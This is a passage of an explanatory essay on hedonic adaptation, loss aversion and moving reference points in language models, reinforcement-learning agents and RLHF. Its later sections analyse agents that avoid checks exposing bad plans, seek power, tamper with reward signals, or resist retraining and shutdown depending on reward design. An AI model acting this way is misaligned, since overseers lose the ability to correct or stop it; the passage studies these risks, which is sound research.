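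During their gambling task, Wang and colleagues asked the OpenAI models to rate their happiness from 0 to 100 every two or three trials. They fitted these ratings with the equation that Rutledge and colleagues had developed for people. No model's weight on prediction errors differed significantly from people's. But all four models had a higher baseline than people, and the effects of past results lasted longer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in people.

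A longer-lasting effect is the opposite of what we would expect from quick adaptation. But this experiment, like the original one with people, didn't test adaptation to a steady reward. The similar weights on prediction errors are also easy to explain without a humanlike mechanism, because a language model could learn from stories that an unlikely win is more exciting than a likely one.

Ratings like these are not evidence that the models feel anything, as Marks and Vollberg state. Human writing contains many reports of how it feels to win or lose, and a model can use them to produce a plausible rating. If the ratings reflected values that guided a model's behaviour, they might predict its choices better than the money did, but they didn't do so reliably. The exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings, and even then a choice model based on money did as well once it allowed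 the simulated participants to differ from each other. This result doesn't prove that ratings and choices come from separate values, because a choice always involves a comparison and a single rating doesn't.

### Copying, prompting or post-training

The simplest explanation for humanlike results is that language models copy what people write about themselves. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy behaviour described in a prompt. In one experiment, the models read about people's responses to a series of coin tosses and then responded to the same tosses. In another, they first read the abstract of a published analysis of loss aversion.

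| What the model read first | λ for GPT-4o | λ for Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment in which people were loss averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Invented experiment in which people favoured gains | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Abstract by Brown and colleagues, reporting λ of about 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, reporting λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In each case, the model moved towards the behaviour it had read about, even though the abstracts present loss aversion as a bias, not as good practice. The instructions may have encouraged this in the experiment with abstracts, where the models had to answer using only the text provided. But the results were similar in the invented experiments, where the instructions contained no such rule. The figures for those experiments come from prompts that described 10,583 participants. When the prompt instead described 43 participants, the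 models' λs were almost the same, although a sample that small is much weaker evidence about people in general.

The copying can also be superficial. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This isn't evidence that people like Tenits better, because 28 is more than 26. GPT-4o still inferred every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then tended to favour Tenits themselves.

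These experiments show that models copy what is in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that models absorb loss aversion from their training data, and GPT-4o's λ of only 1.09 when it read no abstract suggests otherwise. Its training data must have included many statements that losses hurt about twice as much as gains, so if it copied what textbooks say about people, its λ should have been closer to 2.

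The high ratings for gains are also puzzling, because they match neither the textbooks nor the human ratings. Marks and Vollberg suggest that they come from the way people write. Positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages, so a model could learn to describe gains in stronger terms even though people don't feel them more strongly. The tenth model in their study, Llama 3.1 405B, offers some support. It had learned only to continue text, without *post-training*, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions. It also rated gains more intensely than losses, by 37 to 28 for £1, and its exponent was about 0.07. But the pattern appeared in only 62 percent of its simulated participants, and the prompts were an older version with missing spaces and no stated odds. The provider withdrew the model before the researchers could repeat the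 test.

Hayes and colleagues' test of Gemma-7B, another model without post-training, gives a comparable hint about relative value. In the eight-machine task, the model chose the option with the higher relative value 61 percent of the time with a plain record and 91 percent with explicit comparisons. A perfect maximizer would do so 62.5 percent of the time, so only the result with explicit comparisons shows a bias by this measure.

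The comparisons also changed what the network represented internally. The researchers recorded the activity of 3,072 units in its final layer just before it chose. With the plain record, 19 percent of the units tracked the absolute difference between the options and 3 percent tracked the relative difference. With the comparisons, 2 percent tracked the absolute difference and 72 percent tracked the relative difference. So post-training isn't necessary for the bias, at least when the prompt encourages it.

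Research also traces some other preferences to pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama tend to favour words about agency, and those built on Google's Gemma favour words about communion. The underlying language models already had the same leanings before they were made into reward models.

Post-training can strengthen or weaken what a model has learned from text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models predict human behaviour in experiments slightly better than their post-trained versions do, and that the gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of three model families and finds that post-training amplifies expressions of distress in Gemma. Developers can also deliberately change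 a model's attitude to risk by training it on multiple-choice questions about financial and other risks, as *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes.

The type of post-training seems to matter more than whether a model has had any. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of the same open models, and those trained for mathematical reasoning consistently came closer to maximizing their expected payoff. The type of post-training might also explain the decline in loss aversion across OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues suggest that human raters prefer mathematically sound advice and that developers train models to satisfy them, but their experiment could not separate this effect from the many other differences between the models.

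The evidence for an effect of the prompt is stronger, because the researchers changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. Putting each payout on a separate line raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on the $3 choices from 14 to 82 percent, and listing outcomes together made Kimi K2.5's ratings nearly proportional to the money. The task a model is performing has similar effects outside gambling experiments. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models ranked 50 outcomes in much the same order across tasks such as writing a news article or a video script, but that the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors.

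The prompt has a demonstrated effect on relative valuation in language models, and copying and post-training probably influence how strongly a model responds to the prompt. Language models differ in this respect from people, who can't remove hedonic adaptation by changing the format of their salary history. A single value of λ or ω for a language model therefore describes the model and the prompt together.

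### Learners that have never read human text

None of these experiments can show whether the learning task itself produces relative value. A learner that practises only with fixed pairs might never learn how the pairs compare. To rule out imitation, researchers would need to run the same transfer and contrast experiments used with people and animals on learners that have a fixed reward and no human data.

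Suitable learners already exist. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on navigation tasks instead of text. It trained in many environments and learned to find the reward in a new one by using the record of its experience there. It often went straight to the reward after finding it once, and did better than two standard reinforcement learners given the same data. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a network like this for relative value.

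A transfer test could use the eight slot machines. Researchers would train several copies of the network on thousands of sets of machines with different payouts, and vary how often the training included choices between machines from different pairs. A network that often faced these mixed choices would earn more by tracking absolute payouts, while one that never faced them would lose nothing by ignoring how the pairs compared. If the bias appeared in the network trained without mixed choices and shrank in the others as such choices became more common, the learning task would be sufficient to cause the bias.

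To rule out a preference for familiar or often-chosen options, the researchers should present each machine equally often and show the network both payouts but not its own earlier choices. After the transfer test, they could continue training the network on the mixed choices, with the payouts as rewards. If its reward is fixed and the bias lies only in what it has stored, it should learn to choose the machine that pays more. If the bias persisted after enough further training, missing information could not explain it.

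A test of successive negative contrast would need two groups of learners. One would receive a reward of 10 for each response and then only 2, while the other would receive 2 throughout. The first group would show contrast if it responded less than the second after the cut, as rats do.

Researchers would have to average over many copies, since baseline subtraction can look like contrast in a single copy. Suppose that a policy-gradient learner responds 90 percent of the time, that not responding earns nothing, and that its baseline is still 10 when the reward drops to 2. Each response now gives a signal of 2 − 10 = −8, which makes responding slightly less likely, so most copies will begin to respond less. But the few that happen not to respond get a signal of −10, which makes responding much more likely. With small enough steps, the average change is the same as for learners that always received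 2, as the proof about baselines implies, so only a dip in the average would be a sign of contrast.

Researchers need to design the training environments as carefully here as in the transfer test. If a sudden fall in reward usually meant that a better source had appeared elsewhere, a network could learn to stop responding and search, much as a disappointed rat might. Researchers could train one set of networks in environments where a fall had this meaning and another where it carried no information about other sources. If only the first set showed contrast, that would suggest the reaction is a learned strategy for finding food, which would not require a moving reference point in the reward.

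To measure the effect of imitation directly, the researchers could then train more copies of each network on human text as well as the tasks, keeping the tasks in the same written form for every copy. Any bias that appeared only in the copies trained on human text would have come from the text. They could also remove passages about gambling, disappointment and loss from some copies' text to find out whether the bias comes from explicit descriptions of human behaviour or from the way people compare things in ordinary writing.

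## Agents built with a moving reference point

Dubey and colleagues built expectations and comparisons into the reward of simulated agents that had to find food on a 7-by-7 grid with some internal walls. An agent scores 1 for each step it spends on the food square, −1 on a poison square and 0 everywhere else. About one move in ten goes in a random direction.

The designer cares only about the score r, but the agent learns from a different reward:

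reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Q is the agent's value estimate for the action it just took, and ρ (rho) is an *aspiration level* set by the designer. The weights lie between 0 and 1. The plain agent uses only the first term, the expectation agent only the second, the comparison agent only the third, and the combined agent both the second and third. The researchers searched 1,330 combinations of weights on 100 versions of each world and compared the best agent of each type.

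| World | Plain | Expectation | Comparison | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay on the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| As in the second row, on a 13 by 13 grid (12,500 steps) | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

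The comparison agent did far better than the plain agent in every world, but its aspiration level never changed, so it was a fixed-reward learner. The only reference point that moved with experience was Q, and it made little difference in the first two worlds. The gap between 1,322 and 1,447 is small compared with the standard deviation of each type's score across versions of the world, which was about 600. Expectations clearly helped only when the food moved or was hard to find.

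### Why a fixed aspiration level helps

All the agents start with value estimates of zero. Until the plain agent finds food or poison, every move gives it a reward of 0, which is what it predicted, so it learns nothing and wanders at random. The comparison agent gets −ρ for each move that doesn't reach food, so its estimate for that move falls below zero, and the moves it hasn't tried, still at zero, have higher estimates.

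Starting with optimistic estimates has the same effect. Suppose one learner receives r − ρ and starts with estimates of 0, while another receives r and starts with estimates of c = ρ/(1 − γ). If each of the second learner's estimates is c higher than the first learner's, its prediction error is:

r + γ(Q next + c) − (Q + c) = r + γ × Q next − Q − (1 − γ)c = (r − ρ) + γ × Q next − Q

This is the first learner's prediction error. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, so the estimates remain exactly c apart and the learners always choose the same action. The weight w₃ only rescales the numbers.

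In the first world the best aspiration level was 0.9 and γ was 0.99, so the comparison agent behaved like a plain agent whose estimate for every action started at 90. That is about the most any action could be worth, because an agent that slips off the food one step in ten averages roughly 0.9 per step. With the researchers' learning rate of 0.9, an unrewarded move lowers an estimate from 90 to 89.19, which leaves every untried move with a higher estimate.

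Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, give the general result and extend it to neural networks, where it holds approximately. In their maze, subtracting a constant from every reward helped a standard learner find the goal sooner than a method that pays a bonus for rarely visited squares. They point out that an agent must reach a new square to collect such a bonus, whereas optimism about untried actions attracts it beforehand. Adding a constant instead makes untried actions look bad, which is useful when a learner has only a fixed set of past records and can't check its guesses.

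Dubey and colleagues report a test in which comparison could not be reduced to optimistic starting values. For a fixed ρ in a world that never ends, the two are mathematically identical, so their test presumably used different starting values or differed in some other way. The benefit of comparison in the table therefore comes from exploration, and once both agents have fully learned the world, they rank actions the same way.

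### Why expectations help when the world changes

The expectation agent subtracts Q, a forecast of all its future reward, from the reward for a single step. This penalizes actions with a good future. Its prediction error is:

w₂(r − Q) + γ × Q next − Q = (1 + w₂) × [ w₂/(1 + w₂) × r + γ/(1 + w₂) × Q next − Q ]

The expression in square brackets is an ordinary prediction error with a smaller reward and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). The factor in front of the brackets speeds up learning. The expectation agent is therefore a plain agent that learns faster and is more short-sighted. In the first world, the best w₂ was 0.8, which cuts the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.55.

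Such an agent would prefer 1 unit of food one step away, which it values at 0.55, to 10 units five steps away, which it values at 0.50. A plain agent would value them at 0.99 and 9.5. This drawback could not appear in the experiments, because each world had only one source of food at a time. Using an average of past outcomes as the reference point would avoid it, because that leaves a far-sighted learner's ranking of outcomes unchanged.

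Short-sightedness becomes useful when the food moves. Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares. After long practice, the plain agent values the food square at 100, the comparison agent at 5 and the combined agent at 1.04. The table shows how long each agent would take to give up on the square if the agent stayed there after the food had gone. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1, an aspiration level of 0.95 and weights of 1.

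| Agent | Value of the food square | Steps until an untried action looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | Never (the value halves every 693 steps) |
| Expectation | 0.99 | Never (but the value halves every 6.5 steps) |
| Comparison | 5 | 52 |
| Combined | 1.04 | 7 |

The plain agent's estimate falls slowly because, after each disappointing step, it still values the future at 99. Only a random move is likely to get it away in time. The other agents recover sooner. The combined agent is quickest because it has high estimates for the alternatives and gives little weight to future rewards when valuing its current square. A designer could get the same behaviour from a plain agent by changing its discount factor, learning rate and starting estimates.

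### High aspirations and similar options

An aspiration level that is too high makes an agent perform badly. In a version of the four-square world where the agent returned to the start after each meal, the best aspiration level was 0.2. When the researchers set it to 0.6, the comparison agent learned the direct route to the food, then began turning back before reaching it, and only later took the direct route again. The researchers describe this as an aversion to the food.

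The equivalence with optimism explains it. An aspiration level of 0.6 is like expecting 60 from every action, roughly twice what the best route is worth. The agent passes through the start so often that its estimates there fall towards the true values, while its estimates for less visited squares stay at nearly 60. It therefore avoids the food, which would send it back to the start, until its other estimates have fallen too. The 13 by 13 grid has up to 845 combinations of square and action, and 12,500 steps allow only about 15 tries of each, so an agent can spend much of its life lowering its initial estimates.

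In a simplified version of the large grid, lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through raised the comparison agent's average from 132 to 145. This change makes every estimate less optimistic at once, by a tenth of the original excess. Adding expectations to the reward also raised the average to 145.

Dubey and colleagues also found that comparison didn't help when the options were nearly the same. They gave agents 5,000 pulls on ten slot machines whose payouts varied randomly around fixed averages. When the best machine averaged 1 and the others ranged from −1 to 0.9, comparison raised total earnings from 4,384 to 4,649. When the others averaged between 0.87 and 0.97, the plain and comparison agents both earned about 4,790. Payouts had a standard deviation of 1, so an agent would need about 1,250 pulls on each of two machines to tell an average of 0.92 from an average of 1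 with reasonable confidence, which is too many for exploring to increase earnings within 5,000 pulls.

The researchers treat the agent's own reward as a rough measure of its happiness, and by that measure the comparison agent was miserable for no benefit. With an aspiration level of 3.5, its reward averaged about −2.5 per pull. A plain agent with starting estimates of 3.5 would have made the same choices with an average reward of almost 1. We can't tell from the agents' behaviour which of these numbers, if either, resembles a feeling.

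A rising aspiration level affects an agent's choices. When the machines' averages drifted constantly, the best strategy the researchers found started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every pull. This earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for the plain agent and 30,880 for a fixed aspiration level. As the aspiration level rises, the estimate for the machine in use falls, while the estimates for the other machines stay where they were. A machine that the agent has ignored for 200 pulls gains an advantage of up to 1, so the agent eventually tries it again. By the end, the aspiration level was about 26.5, far above what any machine was likely to pay, and the agent's own reward had kept falling even as it earned more and more.

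### Goals that lose their attraction

Dubey and colleagues' agents look for the same food all their lives, whereas Gershman proposes an agent that chooses its own goals. It prefers the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of all the prediction errors it will encounter on the way to that goal. If the agent doesn't revise its value estimates along the way, nearly all the terms in this sum cancel out.

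In this example, the three-year job pays 4, 6 and 8, γ is 0.9, and the learner's estimates for the three years are 10, 9 and 5.

| Year | Reward | Estimate | Prediction error | Discounted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 + 0.9 × 5 − 9 = 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 2.43 |

The discounted errors add up to 5.88, which is the true return of 15.88 minus the first estimate of 10. The later estimates cancel out because each one is added in one year's error and subtracted in the next. The expected prediction error is therefore the true value of a goal minus the agent's estimate of it, or V − V̂.

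A goal the agent has mastered scores zero, however valuable it is, because the agent already knows its value. A goal the agent knows to be impossible also scores zero. Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error, m × V + (1 − m) × (V − V̂), where m is between 0 and 1. The table uses m = 0.2.

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | V − V̂ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
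| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Partly learned | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Known to be impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.26 |

A value maximizer would repeat the mastered goal forever, but Gershman's agent works on the partly learned goal until it has mastered that too. The second goal is then worth only 0.12 under the mixture, so the agent goes back to the first if there is nothing new left to learn.

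Gershman connects this to the way children play. In an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, children asked to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it tended to choose one they had to jump for. Jumping is an inefficient way to get a pencil, but a child can learn from it.

A designer might want an agent like this for discovery. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper on the surprising behaviour of AI systems, presents Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's argument that a fixed objective can prevent discoveries, because the steps leading to them rarely look like progress beforehand. But the designer wouldn't choose the agent's goals, and the agent could still do harm while pursuing a goal, even if it loses interest after reaching it. Gershman's agent pursues each goal efficiently while it lasts, and might also have reason to gather resources useful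 for whatever it wants next.

The expected prediction error also gives an agent a reason to avoid bad news. If the agent's estimate is too high, V − V̂ is negative, and Gershman predicts that the agent will avoid gathering information that would correct it. He cites people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Similarly, an AI system could avoid checks that would show a plan to be worse than it looks.

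Gershman argues that his measure is hard to cheat. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon come to expect it, and one that slowed its learning to stay surprised would lose value. This protection depends on how much value the agent loses by cheating. With m = 0.2, an agent that could lower its estimate of a mastered goal by 0.5 would raise the goal's score by 0.4, and would gain unless it lost at least that much value. Choosing a goal by V − V̂ is also difficult, because the agent has to predict how much better than its estimate the goal will turn out to be, and if it knew that, it could correct the estimate straight away. It would have to predict its own learning in some other way, and Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

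### The argument that hedonic loops make agents safer

Many safety researchers worry less about an agent's goals than about what it would do to achieve them. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) sets out the standard argument that certain intermediate aims are useful for many different final goals, so a sufficiently capable agent will tend to adopt them. The usual examples are money, influence and avoiding being switched off.

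Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023) that the brain's control loops suggest a way to weaken the tendency to seek power. Animals mostly want enough of something, not as much as possible. A hungry person eats, feels full and stops. An AI system with bounded, easily satisfied goals would have much less to gain from power.

Millidge's other argument is based on the hypothalamus, a small brain region that changes what an animal wants from hour to hour. The rest of the brain adjusts without relearning everything. In one experiment he cites, animals that had always disliked very salty water sought it out the first time they were short of salt. Millidge infers that some fairly simple learning algorithm must let an outside system adjust an agent's goals while the agent is running. Engineers could then use the same kind of control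 to correct a badly specified reward or make an agent more cautious.

He proposes one such algorithm. The learner keeps separate value estimates for several basic rewards and adds them up according to its current needs. Suppose going left is worth 8 in food and 1 in water, and going right is worth 2 in food and 6 in water. If food has a weight of 1 and water 0.2, left is worth 8.2 and right 3.2. Reversing the weights makes left worth 2.6 and right 6.4, so the learner changes direction at once.

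This is exact only if the learner's later behaviour stays the same. An animal that usually walks past a stream on its way to food may assign no water value to the path, because its estimates assume that it will walk past again. When thirsty, it would then stop at the stream if it were already there, but wouldn't head there from a distance. Millidge therefore turns to *linear reinforcement learning*, where whole policies can be combined like this, though only for a restricted class of problems. He calls the evidence that this would work in large systems speculative.

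In the comments on his essay, one reader pointed out that a driver who half wants to turn left and half wants to turn right should not steer between the two. An agent that averages policies has this problem, but it could avoid it by picking one policy and sticking to it. Another reader argued that adjusting a reward is no different from changing a fact about the world that the reward depends on, which is the same redescription that makes a reference point part of the state. For safety, it still matters whether the agent can change that fact itself. If its reward depends on a hunger signal, it may be able to interfere with the signal instead of eating.

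People already do this occasionally. Millidge mentions bulimia, in which a person eats to quiet hunger and then gets rid of the food. He also suspects that many people would remove their own hedonic loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up a tolerance. This is a serious problem for his argument. The control he describes may last in humans mainly because they can't alter their hedonic loops, and an advanced AI system may have much better access to its own workings than people have to theirs.

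A third commenter made the related point that flexible goals are useful only while someone else controls them. Once an agent becomes autonomous, the commenter argued, it will pursue whatever it wants, even if its designers could once have easily changed its goals. Millidge replied that people remain remarkably obedient to basic drives such as hunger, and that they are less committed to morality because no such drive directly enforces it. If so, the method would work best for the simplest values.

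Bounded goals don't always remove the reason to seek power either. One commenter had argued separately that *satisficers*, agents that accept any outcome above some threshold, can still tend to seek power. Roughly, if being switched off leaves one possible outcome and staying on leaves nine, then for most goals an acceptable outcome is more likely to be among the nine. The same commenter doubted that this argument applies to real systems that people call satisficing.

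### Agents that are never satisfied

Millidge treats hunger and the hedonic treadmill as examples of the same thing, but they have almost opposite effects on how much an agent wants. Hunger has a fixed target, so after a large meal another is worth little. On the treadmill, the target rises with what the agent has, so adaptation alone doesn't limit how much the agent wants. In the simple model with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, a further permanent rise of 1 is worth 9.2 to an agent whether it is used to 10 or 1,000.

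A moving reference doesn't make the agent greedier than a plain maximizer either, since both rank outcomes in the same order. The danger is greater if a designer combines a moving reference with a bounded goal. Suppose an agent is content whenever its reward is at least 10. If the reward is x, an x of 10 will satisfy it forever. If the reward is x − b, and b starts at 0, x has to rise by 1 at every step to keep the agent content. After 1,000 steps x has to be 1,010, and the requirement keeps growing without limit.

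A moving reference point matters for a proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. Otherwise, a system that could have cooperated has a reason to work against them. For example, a system that wanted a high reward score might behave well in return for one. If its reference point rose with each reward, developers could have to give it much more after a year than in the first month for the same behavior.

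### Agents that resist losses

An agent that gives losses extra weight might fight to keep what it has. The next table shows the value of a permanent gain or loss of 5 units to an agent that has fully adapted to its current resources. If the penalty for effort is fixed and doesn't fade, these values also give the most effort the agent would put in to get the gain or prevent the loss.

| Agent | Gain of 5 | Loss of 5 |
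|---|---|---|
| Plain, rewarded with x | 500 | 500 |
| Adapting, λ = 1 | 46 | 46 |
| Adapting, λ = 2 | 46 | 92 |

The loss-averse agent would work twice as hard to keep 5 units as to get them, so taking back a budget would be harder than refusing to grant it. The agent could also resist retraining if it judges its future by its present reward and expects the new version to collect less of x. But the plain agent never gets used to having less, so it would work over five times as hard as the loss-averse agent to prevent the same loss.

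Whether an agent would resist being switched off depends on where zero lies on its reward scale, a choice that is harmless in a world that never ends. Suppose an agent receives 10 units at every step and counts nothing after it is switched off. An agent with no reference point would lose a return of 1,000. An agent that has fully adapted to 10 expects a reward of 0 at every future step, so it would lose nothing. An agent with a fixed aspiration level of 12 expects −2 at every step, so it would gain 200. An agent whose rewards always fall below its aspiration level could therefore be easier to stop, but an agent that gains from being switched off is unlikely to be reliable.

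The designer could instead treat being switched off as an outcome of 0 that the agent still compares with its old standard. The adapted agent would then lose 92, or 183 with λ = 2. Human psychology doesn't determine which of these an engineer should choose.

### Tests of agents with bounded goals

The closest recent experiments test bounded goals with fixed targets, not agents whose reference point rises. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), two simulated agents must each regulate their own energy. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on its partner to feed it, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. A bounded goal can be entirely selfish, so an agent that cared only about its own energy would have little reason to feed its partner for the partner's sake. The researchers therefore link the agents' internal states so that one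 agent's shortage can affect the other. They also describe how an agent could learn how its own expressions reflect its internal state, then use this to infer its partner's hidden state from the partner's expressions.

*BioBlue: Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, 2025) tests whether the old worry about agents that maximize one quantity without limit still applies to language models. It uses simple simulations based on biology and economics, some of which require the model to keep a quantity within a healthy range. The paper reports that the models seem at first to respect limits and balance several objectives. As the interaction continues, they drift towards maximizing a single measure without limit, particularly when they have several objectives to balance.

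This is evidence against relying on a description of a bounded goal to keep a language model within bounds. It is weaker evidence against Millidge's proposal, which would build the limit into the reward during training and have a separate control loop adjust it. The drift could have a simpler cause than a hidden desire for more. A model that reads a long record of its own actions may start to repeat the most common one, and if that action increases some quantity, repeating it will look like maximization. Researchers could test this by giving a model an invented record in which the most common action reduces the quantity. If the model then pushed the quantity below its healthy range, repetition would be the better explanation.

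## Learning what people want when their reference points move

Unlike the agents in the last section, an AI system that serves people has to learn its reward, which may be fixed, from people whose reference points move. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a system's answers, then train the system to score well on it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that RLHF assumes people make these judgements rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. Someone who judges this week by comparing it with last week doesn't fit that assumption.

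### The same meals, rated 8 and 5

Suppose a service plans a woman's meals, and each week she rates them by comparison with the week before:

rating = 5 + x − b

Here x is the quality of this week's meals and b is the quality of last week's. The formula is the simple model of hedonic adaptation with η = 1, plus 5 to keep the ratings between 0 and 10. Meals of quality 6 get a rating of 8 after a week of quality 3, and a rating of 5 after a week of quality 6.

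A system that treats each rating as a fixed reward plus random error would average the two and estimate 6.5. It would also expect more ratings to make its estimates more accurate, which may not happen. Suppose the service rotates three plans in a fixed order:

| Plan | Quality | Plan the week before | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | Best | 1 |
| Good | 6 | Basic | 8 |
| Best | 7 | Good | 6 |

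The system would rank the good plan above the best one, and each further rotation would make it more confident in that ranking. This resembles the relative value bias in transfer tests, except that here the observer makes the mistake. The service could avoid it by choosing each week's plan at random. The reference point would then be the same on average for every plan, so the differences between average ratings would match the differences in quality. This is no longer guaranteed if the service picks plans based on past ratings.

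Ratings can also reward a service for deliberately serving worse meals at first. Suppose the woman is used to meals of quality 6, and the developers judge the service by her rating in the fourth week. If the service provides meals of quality 6 all four weeks, the final rating is 5. If it provides meals of quality 3 for three weeks and then 6, the final rating is 8. Adding up all four ratings doesn't fix this. Both totals are 20, even though the meal qualities add up to 24 in the first case and 15 in the second.

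### What a model of the reference point can recover

A system that knows how the reference point b moves can recover x from the rating, since x = rating − 5 + b. The table shows the recovered values for the four weeks with the poor start, using one correct model of how b moves and two incorrect ones.

| Week | True quality | Rating | Correct model | Starting b guessed as 0 instead of 6 | Speed guessed as η = 0.5 instead of 1 |
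|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |

A wrong starting point lowers every estimate by 6 but leaves the differences between weeks correct, which is enough to choose between plans. A wrong speed makes identical meals seem to improve. The system could work out the speed by assuming that a plan's quality is the same every week, because only η = 1 then makes the first three estimates equal. If the woman had really grown to like the plan, this assumption would be false and the estimated speed wrong.

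Side-by-side comparisons avoid some of these problems. If she compares two plans at the same moment, the difference in felt value is (x₁ − b) − (x₂ − b) = x₁ − x₂, so the reference point cancels out. But this requires felt value to be linear in x − b, and loss aversion makes it nonlinear.

Researchers commonly build reward models on the assumption that people are *Boltzmann rational*, meaning they choose the better of two options more often when the difference in value is larger. The probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)), where β measures how consistently people choose it. Suppose people compare outcomes worth 8 and 6, with β = 1 and λ = 2.

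| Reference point | Felt value of 8 | Felt value of 6 | Difference | How often people choose 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 7 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | −4 | −8 | 4 | 98% |

A system that ignored the reference point would infer a difference twice as large from people used to 10 as from people used to 5. It might then prioritize raising an outcome from 6 to 8 for the first group over raising one from 6 to 9 for the second. This is an error if loss aversion is a bias, but not if it is a sign that relief from a loss really matters more.

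Researchers have tried to correct for bias by adjusting β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that vary β with the type of feedback or the expertise of the rater. According to the paper, the problem with adjusting β for a whole scenario is that it discounts every response, including those from people who avoided the bias. Adjusting β also can't reverse a difference, only stretch or shrink it. A shift in the reference point can reverse a choice between gambles, as with the person who takes a certain $50 but gambles once she thinks of $100 as hers.

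*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) includes the reference point explicitly. It assumes that a person learns from experience, and that each prediction error passes through a value function like the one in prospect theory before it changes her estimates. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of that function until the model's behaviour matches hers. With a reference point of zero, any result better than expected counts as a gain.

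For example, suppose an option pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, and bad surprises count double (λ = 2). The person's estimate, V, settles where 10 − V = 2 × V, at about 3.3. An observer who assumed she weighed good and bad surprises equally would conclude that the option was worth only 3.3 to her on average, but one who knew λ could recover the true average of 5.

Mistakes can even make values easier to learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a *no-regret* learner, one whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time. In general, an observer can learn which action such a learner prefers in each state, but nothing else about its preferences. If someone always picks the better of two meal plans, her choices don't show how much better it is. But if she picks the worse one 12 percent of the time, an observer who knows β can estimate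 the difference. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that found human irrationality can help an observer infer rewards, as long as the observer models it correctly.

### Values or biases

But an observer may not be able to find the correct model from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, an observer therefore can't rule out any reward, even if they know what the person would do in every situation.

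Suppose a man gives up his evenings to earn a raise, and a year later he rates his life no higher than before. There are at least three possible explanations.

| What he values | Why his rating is no higher | How an assistant should help |
|---|---|---|
| The higher pay itself | He now judges his life by a tougher standard | Help him earn more |
| Feeling satisfied | He adapted and, because of projection bias, didn't foresee it | Suggest that he keep his evenings |
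| Continual improvement | He adapted, as he expected, and is working towards the next raise | Help him arrange for his pay to rise in steps |

Choices may not separate these explanations. As the earlier derivation showed, a learner rewarded with x − b that fully foresees its adaptation makes the same choices as one rewarded with x. Ratings could separate the explanations, but only if the man hasn't changed how he uses the scale.

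Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a person wants from her behavior by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with competing theories. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. In one, the person has no preferences and her planner just lists what she does. Another reverses the true explanation, so that a person who is good at getting what she wants is described as wanting the opposite and being equally bad at getting it. The reversed explanation predicts exactly the same behavior and adds very little to the length of the program.

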